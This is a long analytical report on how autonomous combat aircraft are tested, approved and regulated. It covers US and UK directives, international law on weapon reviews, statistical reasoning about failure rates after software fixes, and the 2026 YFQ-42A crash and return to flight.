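The main US rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Testing must provide sufficient confidence that a weapon will work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The directive's definition of failure includes jamming, decoys, cyberattacks and unanticipated situations on the battlefield as well as malfunctions. An evaluator therefore can't disregard the friendly-fire scenario in the example just because an enemy caused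 it.

The directive mainly concerns unintended engagements, which are uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. It requires developers to minimise these engagements, but defines minimising as reducing them to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It adds that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could do by never firing.

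The directive allows a trade-off between safety and performance but does not quantify acceptable risk. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, described a stricter standard in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). He said people must have confidence that AI will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered". Taken literally, that standard would also rule out crewed aircraft.

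Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon system before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. In the second review they must verify, among other things, that:

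- testers have assessed the system under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, to a degree that matches the consequences of an unintended engagement;
- engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour;
- somebody will monitor changes in its use and surroundings that could cause failures;
- lawyers have completed a legal review.

The first requirement gives severity some weight of its own, because a weapon that could do more harm needs stronger evidence.

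The officials must also verify that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person can do this by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so a person does not have to approve each shot.

Semi-autonomous weapon systems are exempt from the senior review, so a collaborative combat aircraft that attacks only targets a pilot has selected could enter service without it. The directive also exempts some operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, if they engage only equipment. Shooting down a missile aimed at a crewed fighter might qualify, but shooting down an enemy fighter with a pilot inside would be harder to justify under this exemption. The example aircraft would need the review even with the confirmation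 requirement, because it would still choose its own targets in cleared areas.

Commanders must use each weapon in a manner consistent with its testing, certification and approval. A commander who needs the aircraft urgently can accept the risk of an approved use but can't approve a new use. When the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if one of the reviewing officials asks. The waiver clause covers only that review. The duties to test the weapon and examine its legality are in other parts of the directive, so as the clause is worded, they still apply.

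Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers. With full transparency, an enemy could learn which flaws to look for. But if the department publishes nothing, nobody outside it can compare the risks officials have accepted for different weapons.

### Changes to the directive in 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, President Trump gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. Just Security described the update as pending in July, and no new version appears to have become public since. No waiver for a combat aircraft is publicly known either, but the department could grant one without announcing it.

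The president's memorandum requires military AI to be both reliable and robust, but does not rank the two requirements. A reliable system performs without failure under given conditions, while a robust one maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended use. The example aircraft does well in ordinary conditions and badly in one unusual condition, so it is much more reliable than robust.

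A Senate committee's draft legislation would put the senior review into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adaptive adversaries, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The House committee's version would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

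Rules of this kind also depend on programmes following them. For a report published in October, government auditors surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but an official who accepts a risk because someone will monitor the system for failures needs to know who will do it.

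### The British approach

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It covers defence AI in general, while the US directive covers only weapons. Defence organisations must appoint senior officers responsible for AI, assess ethical risks as well as safety, and keep testing a system throughout its life. Proposals with more ethical risk go to more senior people for approval. Like the US directive, JSP 936 sets no general limit on the rate of wrongful engagements.

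In British military aviation, duty holders are personally accountable for risks to life. They must show that a risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. In practice, they must adopt a further protection unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

A British duty holder who rejected the example's confirmation requirement would have to explain why losing 300 completed missions in 10,000 was grossly disproportionate to the benefit of preventing 19 of every 20 wrongful engagements. The US safety standard also calls for programmes to reduce risks as far as cost, schedule and performance allow, but under it an official can more easily decide that performance matters more than reducing the risk.

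### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review every new weapon and determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Britain is a party to the treaty. The United States is not, but its own policy requires legal reviews of the weapons it acquires, and Directive 3000.09 also requires them for modified autonomous weapons. US reviewers ask whether a weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether a specific rule bans it.

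Reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use. The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the treaty explains that a state does not have to foresee every possible misuse, because people can misuse almost any weapon. A rifle is lawful even though a soldier could shoot a prisoner with it. Reviewers also consider accuracy and reliability, but a low rate of accidental failure would not normally make a weapon unlawful, since every weapon sometimes malfunctions.

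It is less clear whether expected use includes failures that an opponent can predictably cause. One argument for including them is that combat aircraft are normally used against an enemy who fights back. Jamming and deception are ordinary parts of air warfare, and the US directive requires testers to consider them. The commentary's exception for misuse doesn't obviously apply, since the air force would be using the aircraft as intended when the enemy deceived it.

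The other answer is that a review covers what a state's own forces will do with a weapon, not what the enemy will do to it. Any weapon can be deceived, so a rule against deceivable weapons would ban them all. Some deceptions are also illegal, such as using civilians to lure an attack, and a state could argue that it need not account for other people's crimes when planning its weapons.

The first answer is more convincing once testers have found the failure and intelligence analysts expect an enemy to use it, because the state then anticipates the failure. Reviewers could still approve the aircraft, since Article 36 covers "some or all circumstances", provided that a pilot confirms targets wherever the enemy might create the dangerous condition. Under the second answer, the reviewers would set no such requirement, and each commander would have to consider the danger without it.

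### Malfunctions, indiscriminate weapons and careless attacks

The law of armed conflict mainly protects civilians and people who are no longer fighting. It has few rules on accidental attacks on a military's own forces, so the friendly-fire flaw would not by itself make the example aircraft unlawful. Militaries deal with that danger through safety rules and discipline.

Suppose, however, that the flaw also affects ground targets, and in the dangerous condition the aircraft attacks civilian buses 40% of the time. The legal position would then depend on what people knew and how they used the aircraft.

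If an autonomous aircraft malfunctioned and destroyed a bus because of a flaw that nobody could reasonably have found, a commander who had taken proper care would not normally be guilty of a war crime. Lawyers disagree about whether the state would still be responsible for the mistake.

A weapon is indiscriminate if its users cannot direct it at a specific military target or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. No treaty sets an error rate above which a weapon counts as indiscriminate. An aircraft that makes such an error in 2 of every 100,000 missions is very unlikely to count as one. If the enemy could create the conditions for that error throughout the war zone, the argument for calling the aircraft indiscriminate there would be much stronger.

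A commander using a lawful weapon can still break the law by failing to take feasible precautions. Under Additional Protocol I, people who plan attacks on land targets must do everything feasible to verify that those targets are military, and must choose weapons and methods that minimise harm to civilians. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. A precaution is feasible if it is practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. If a pilot has a working link and time to confirm the target, asking for confirmation is probably feasible.

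The law allows attacks on military targets that are expected to harm some civilians nearby, as long as the harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. That comparison applies to the attack as a whole, not the entire campaign. An air force may use a break-even rate to choose which aircraft to buy, but a commander can't use it to justify an unlawful attack on a bus by pointing to 1,000 missions completed elsewhere.

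### How knowledge of a failure changes a commander's duties

The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Before the engineers find the flaw, a commander has no reason to treat the dangerous condition differently from any other. Once they find it, the average failure rate of 2 in 100,000 missions no longer applies when the condition is present. A commander who can see the condition then knows that the aircraft will attack a bus 40% of the time if one is there.

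The commander then has to consider waiting, approaching from another direction, requiring a pilot's confirmation or using a different weapon. A commander who ignored these options when they were feasible could hardly claim to have taken every feasible precaution. If the enemy is creating the condition deliberately, the commander also has to find out where and how often. An enemy who uses civilians as bait breaks the law, but the attacker still has a duty to protect them.

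This could discourage an air force from looking for failures, since its commanders would have less to answer for if they knew less. The standard of reasonably available information weakens that incentive, because a commander who avoided an obvious warning would have a weak defence. Directive 3000.09 also requires the services to train commanders in a system's limitations, including those that result from enemy action. That is difficult if the air force keeps a flaw secret to hide it from the enemy. A warning that described only the conditions to avoid, and not how the software fails, would give commanders what they need and reveal less if it leaked.

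### The Red Cross and the states that oppose new limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross considers the existing rules insufficient. In 2021 it called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people, as well as unpredictable ones, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it wants to limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use. It would allow them only where no civilians are present, and would require human supervisors who are able to intervene.

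What the proposed ban would cover depends heavily on what counts as predictable. The engineers in the example can predict fairly well how the aircraft behaves in the dangerous condition, but not which flaws they have missed or which ones an enemy will find. If predictability means knowing how a system will behave in every situation, the ban would exclude almost any aircraft flown by a neural network, whereas many would be allowed if a well-supported failure rate is enough.

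Russia, India and the United States are among the states that have resisted a new treaty on autonomous weapons. They argue that existing law prohibits indiscriminate weapons and requires precautions, whatever the technology. In 2023, the United States and several allies proposed draft articles that largely restated these rules for autonomous weapons. US officials add that autonomy could protect civilians by making attacks more accurate. A treaty would also need an agreed definition of "autonomous weapons", and Just Security observes that the term has no settled meaning.

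The opposition also rests partly on military need. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, which could operate where an enemy has cut communications. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the US military's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April, suggests that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

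Both sides accept that a weapon nobody can direct is unlawful, but they would treat a rare failure differently. The Red Cross's proposal would bar the example aircraft from choosing its own targets near civilians, however low its failure rate. The proposal's opponents defend existing law, under which a low enough failure rate combined with feasible precautions could make the same use lawful.

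## Revising the judgement after fixes, accidents and use in service

An official who accepts a risk accepts it for one version of the aircraft, flying the missions the evaluators expected. Engineers then change the software, some aircraft crash, and crews find uses nobody planned. Any of these can change how much an earlier failure should count.

### What a clean retest establishes

In the invented example, engineers repair the flaw that makes the aircraft fire on a friendly, and think the repair is 80% likely to work. They replay the dangerous condition ten times in a simulator, and the aircraft holds its fire each time. If the repair had failed, the aircraft would still fire in 40% of replays, so it would have only a 0.6% chance of getting through all ten. Bayes' rule combines these figures:

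confidence in the fix = 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6^10) = about 99.8%

The known scenario now poses very little direct danger. The air force expected it to cause 0.2 accidental wrongful engagements per 10,000 missions before the fix, and expects about 0.0003 after the ten replays.

The calculation assumes that the fix either works completely or does nothing. Suppose the engineers had thought it 60% likely to work completely, 20% likely to do nothing, and 20% likely to work partly, so that the aircraft still fired in 5% of replays. A partly repaired aircraft has a 60% chance of passing ten replays, so after ten clean replays the engineers could be only 83% confident of a complete fix. They would need 55 clean replays to be 98% confident. The replays also have to differ in details such as sensor noise and timing. If the engineers feed identical data to a program that always responds the same way,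 ten replays provide no more evidence than one.

These replays all test a condition the engineers already knew about. The repaired software may now recognise a friendly aircraft seen from behind against low sun but still misread one against a bright cloud. The Go program KataGo repeatedly lost to variations on attacks its developers had defended against. A separate team should therefore create variants the developers have not seen. If the aircraft fires in 3 of 200 variants, the fix was too narrow, even though confidence in the original scenario is still 99.8%.

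A fix can also introduce a new fault. If the engineers made the software less likely to classify aircraft near the sun as hostile, it might not fire when a real enemy attacked from that direction. The ten replays could not reveal this, because they contained no enemy. Engineers look for such faults by regression testing, or rerunning the tests that the old software passed. These tests can show that the aircraft has lost an ability it used to have, but they can't reveal a new failure in a situation they don't cover.

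The weight a repaired failure should still carry depends mostly on its cause. A mistyped number in one part of the program is little evidence of errors elsewhere, but a neural network that learned to rely on one misleading visual cue has probably learned others like it. In the earlier example, where a search found one flaw 490 times and ten others once each, repairing the main flaw would remove 98% of the cases but leave ten of the eleven flaws. An evaluator can give full credit for the repaired scenario and still treat the original failure as evidence that similar failures remain.

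### Reliability growth curves

When engineers repair faults throughout a test programme, the average failure rate makes the aircraft look worse than it now is. A reliability growth curve corrects for this by fitting a trend to the failures so far. In a common version, the total number of failures *N* after *n* missions follows a power law:

*N* = *a* × *n*^*b*

current failure rate = *b* × *N*/*n*

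The second line is the slope of the curve. If *b* is 1, the aircraft is not improving, and the current rate equals the average. The further *b* falls below 1, the faster the aircraft is improving.

The example aircraft failed to complete 24 of its 300 missions. Suppose that engineers had been repairing it all along and that 12 of the failures came in the first hundred missions, 7 in the next and 5 in the last. A curve with *b* = 0.6 fits these numbers well. The average failure rate is 8%, but the current rate is 0.6 × 8%, or 4.8%, so the aircraft now completes about 95% of its missions, compared with 92% over all 300. If the trend continued to mission 1,200, the failure rate would fall to 2.8%.

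This forecast is useful for routine performance if the missions stay equally difficult and the team counts failures the same way throughout. Better weather or easier missions would produce the same shape of curve even if the aircraft had not improved. The forecast also assumes that later repairs will be as effective as earlier ones, but common faults tend to show up first and the rest take longer to find.

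The curve cannot usefully estimate the rate of wrongful engagements. The aircraft has had none in its test missions, so *N* is zero and the formula gives a current rate of zero for any value of *b*. A programme cannot use the trend from its other failures either, because improving the landing gear does not improve target recognition. Even for routine failures, the curve describes one design that improves in small steps, so an air force that retrains the neural network or changes supplier should start a new curve.

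### Test evidence from earlier software

Suppose the repaired example aircraft flies 100 more missions without a wrongful engagement. If the earlier 300 still count, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.75%. If they don't, the bound is about 3%, three times what it was before the repair.

That result is the best argument for keeping old evidence. If evaluators discarded earlier evidence after every update, fixing a deadly flaw would make an aircraft look more dangerous, and the programme would have a reason to leave flaws unfixed. Most updates also leave the airframe, engine and sensors unchanged. The X-62A team kept changing its software between test flights, so under such a rule it would have had almost no evidence at any point.

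The argument for discarding old evidence is that a small change can affect behaviour it was not meant to affect. This is especially true of a neural network, because retraining can change the numbers that determine its behaviour in every situation, including those it used to handle well. If old missions still counted in full, a programme could also install largely new software and claim the safety record of the software it replaced.

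Some evaluators compromise by counting each old mission as a fraction of a new one. If the fraction is one half, the example's record counts as 250 missions and the bound is 1.2%. But nobody can measure the right fraction, so the bound can look like a statistic even though it depends on a guess.

A better way is to find out what the update changed. Engineers can feed the sensor recordings from the 300 missions to both versions of the software and compare their decisions. The old evidence remains relevant where the decisions match, but the aircraft needs new tests where they differ. The comparison becomes unreliable after the new software chooses a different turn, because the recording contains only sensor data from the original path. The comparison also covers only the situations that arose in those missions. An evaluator who is still unsure can report both bounds and explain the assumptions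 about the update behind each one.

### The YFQ-42A crash

General Atomics' YFQ-42A, the prototype of the FQ-42A that the US Air Force is now buying, failed, was fixed and returned to flight in 2026. One crashed on 6 April soon after taking off from the company's Gray Butte airfield near Palmdale, California, according to Geekweek's *Katastrofa drona przyszłości. YFQ-42A spadł z nieba tuż po starcie* (2026). The crash destroyed the aircraft but hurt nobody. The company stopped all YFQ-42A flights but continued ground tests.

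After reviewing the crash with the Air Force, General Atomics reported in *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, the point at which it balances. An autopilot with the wrong figures can move the controls too much or too little, and just after take-off the aircraft has little height in which to recover. Engineers changed the software, and technical authorities evaluated and endorsed the change. Flights resumed on 20 May, 44 days after the crash, according to Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* (2026). About four weeks later, the Air Force awarded the production contracts described in D'Urso's *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts* (2026).

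Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* reports that the company's president, David Alexander, traced the fault to a new high-performance autopilot developed for this prototype. General Atomics' drones have logged more than 9 million flight hours, but the new autopilot had flown hardly any of them. An evaluator who relied on the company's long record would have credited the new part with the reliability of older ones.

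The crash provided almost no evidence about the aircraft's combat autonomy. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026), the autopilot is part of the flight software, which handles basic flying. The separate mission software, from Shield AI and Collins Aerospace, is the "AI pilot" that turns a human operator's directions into manoeuvres. A mistake about the aircraft's balance does not show whether the mission software would recognise a friendly fighter. Successful flights may reveal just as little. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* reports that, in a test before the crash, Collins's software carried out an operator's commands on a YFQ-42A for more than four hours, but following commands accurately is a different skill from choosing a target.

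Still, the mission software depends on the autopilot to fly the manoeuvres it selects, and a combat aircraft's weight and balance change whenever it burns fuel or releases a weapon. The Air Force approached weapon release in stages. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile And Did It From Its Weapons* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that flights with inert weapons checked the aircraft's handling before its first missile shot in November. The target was digital, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons* (Stassis, 2026). The shot showed that the aircraft could release a missile from its internal bay and keep flying, but did not test whether the software could tell a friendly aircraft from an enemy one.

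Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programmes, said the response to the crash validated the decision "to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", according to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*. He has a good case with this fault, which led to the loss of one aircraft and six weeks of flying in testing but in service might have caused a crash near crewed fighters or grounded a fleet in wartime.

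However, repairing one autopilot doesn't show that the approach works for every kind of fault. A crash after take-off is obvious, but if the mission software briefly classifies a friendly as hostile on an unarmed flight, the aircraft lands normally, and the test team will learn of the error only if it records and checks those classifications.

Helfrich also credited the use of more than one supplier, because Anduril's YFQ-44A kept flying while the YFQ-42A was on the ground. Having a second supplier helped because the fault was in General Atomics' own autopilot. If both types ran the same mission software, a flaw in it could ground both.

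### Testing in exercises

After accepting an aircraft, an air force can keep testing it by recording what its sensors detect and how its software responds, then looking for decisions that would have been dangerous. It can also run new software in the background, without letting it control the aircraft, and compare its decisions with the current version's. Loading the new version onto a few aircraft first limits the damage from any new fault.

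In 2026, the US Air Force began to collect operational test data from exercises run by the people who will use the aircraft. Its Experimental Operations Unit, which develops tactics for collaborative combat aircraft, flew the YFQ-44A from Edwards Air Force Base in the spring, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. From 20 to 24 July, the unit flew both the YFQ-44A and the YFQ-42A at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, according to TWZ's *Fury Loyal Wingman Arrives At Creech AFB For Agile Combat Deployment Trials* (2026). UK Defence Journal's *New American combat drones armed and flown in desert* mentions a picture of a YFQ-42A landing there on 22 July, two months after the type returned to flight.

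At Creech, crews practised servicing and refuelling the aircraft, loading them with inert missiles and relaunching them, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). The aircraft also flew near crewed ones and took part in simulated scenarios. The Air Force's operational test centre observed the exercise under a new, faster process. MeriTalk reported that the centre's commander, Brigadier General Jesse Friedel, said such exercises could inform fielding decisions "well ahead of the normal process".

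The flying has since become more ambitious. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported in November that Shield AI's software had flown several of the aircraft in formation and carried out tactics for fighting beyond visual range. In early December, two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew about 1,785 miles from Creech to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise. Emerald Flag usually concentrates on networks and command systems, according to *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026). The aircraft were to join crewed fighters in a practice offensive against enemy air power. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the unit's director of operations, said in September that their part would be small but would help build trust and check whether the radio and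 target-designation button worked properly.

An exercise is a good way to find this kind of problem. Operators misread displays, links drop when many aircraft share them, and ground crews load weapons in combinations that the engineers never tried. A loading mistake could expose an error in weight and balance like the one that destroyed the YFQ-42A. But exercises involve few flights. The table uses an invented figure of 40 sorties for one exercise.

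| How often the failure occurs | Chance of seeing it at least once in 40 sorties |
|---|---|
| 1 sortie in 20 | 87% |
| 1 in 100 | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.2% |

The dangerous condition in the example arises in 1 mission in 20,000, so an exercise would almost certainly miss it unless testers created it. They could ask a friendly pilot to approach from the dangerous angle while a safety device blocked the autonomous aircraft's weapons, and record whether the software tried to fire. To help estimate how often the condition arises, testers could also search the flight paths of every crewed aircraft in the exercise for moments when an autonomous wingman would have met it. This would give them many more cases than the few autonomous aircraft alone.

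Some failures will remain hidden however many sorties the aircraft fly. Inert missiles cannot reveal a fault in live ones, and an opponent bound by agreed rules will not find the weaknesses that a real enemy might. Crews who know that nobody is shooting at them may also supervise the aircraft more carefully than they would in combat. Having the users run the exercise makes it more realistic but also lets them choose easy scenarios. The test centre therefore needs to set some of the scenarios itself if it wants to use the results in a fielding decision.

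### When to restrict or ground a fleet

Commanders who wait for an accident before deciding how to respond will face pressure either to keep flying or to stop. Rules written in advance help them resist either pressure. The table gives a possible set of rules for the example aircraft.

| Event | Immediate response | When to lift it |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft fires on a friendly or a civilian, or a safety device blocks such a shot outside a staged test | Require a pilot's confirmation for every shot by aircraft with that software, or ground them if confirmation might also fail | After engineers reproduce the failure, fix it and test unseen variants |
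| A crash with an unknown cause | Stop flying that type of aircraft | After investigators rule out or repair a shared fault |
| More crashes or failed missions than expected | Restrict the missions where they occur | After the cause is known and new flights show the expected rate |
| New software or a new kind of mission | Require confirmation | After tests cover the change |
| An enemy obtains a wreck or a copy of the software | Assume the enemy knows every unrepaired flaw, and require confirmation where it could exploit one | After engineers repair those flaws |

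A single wrongful engagement can justify restricting a whole fleet. Suppose one occurs in the first 100 missions of a war, before the flaw has been fixed. The chance of this would be about 0.2% if the enemy were not involved, but about 87% if the enemy were creating the dangerous condition in 5% of missions. Even an air force that had previously thought there was only a 1% chance that the enemy was doing this should now put it at about 81%, assuming there is no third explanation.

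Crashes are different because the air force expects some. The example aircraft is expected to crash about once in 2,000 missions. If three crashes in 2,000 missions trigger a restriction, there is an 8% chance of imposing it when the crash rate has not changed, and a 58% chance of detecting that the rate has tripled. If the trigger is four crashes, the chance of a false alarm falls to 2%, but the chance of detecting the change falls to 35%. The better trigger depends on the consequences of being wrong. The example air force completes about three fewer missions in every 100 if it requires confirmation, and about seven fewer if it replaces the aircraft with crewed fighters. It can therefore justify requiring confirmation on weaker evidence than it would need to ground the fleet.

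### Vivid accidents and repeated warnings

A dramatic accident can receive too much weight. If the example aircraft crashed in front of television cameras during its first 200 missions, many people would conclude that it was less safe than promised. But at the expected crash rate, there is a 10% chance of at least one crash that early, so the accident is only weak evidence that the estimate was wrong. A short pause to look for a fault shared by other aircraft is sensible, as it was for the YFQ-42A, but cancelling the programme would need better evidence. Engineers may also spend months making the aircraft safe in the exact circumstances of a vivid failure and neglect flaws that have attracted no attention.

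The opposite error is to explain away a series of warnings. Both the Patriot and the Gettysburg shootdowns followed such warnings, which came from flight tests years earlier in the Patriot's case and from weeks of equipment faults in the Gettysburg's. Reviewers can easily dismiss a warning when they consider it alone, because it often has a plausible innocent explanation.

Suppose a test team records the example aircraft briefly classifying a friendly as hostile five times, and reviewers judge each incident 90% likely to be a fault of the test range. If the five judgements are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one incident was a real error by the aircraft. If the incidents look alike, the reviewers should also suspect a common cause, which they could miss if they close each case separately.

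A programme can guard against this by keeping a single log of everything the aircraft did, regardless of which explanations the reviewers accepted, and asking somebody outside the programme to read all of it. It can also test the explanations. If engineers attribute a failure to a faulty radio at the test range, they can replace the radio and fly the mission again.
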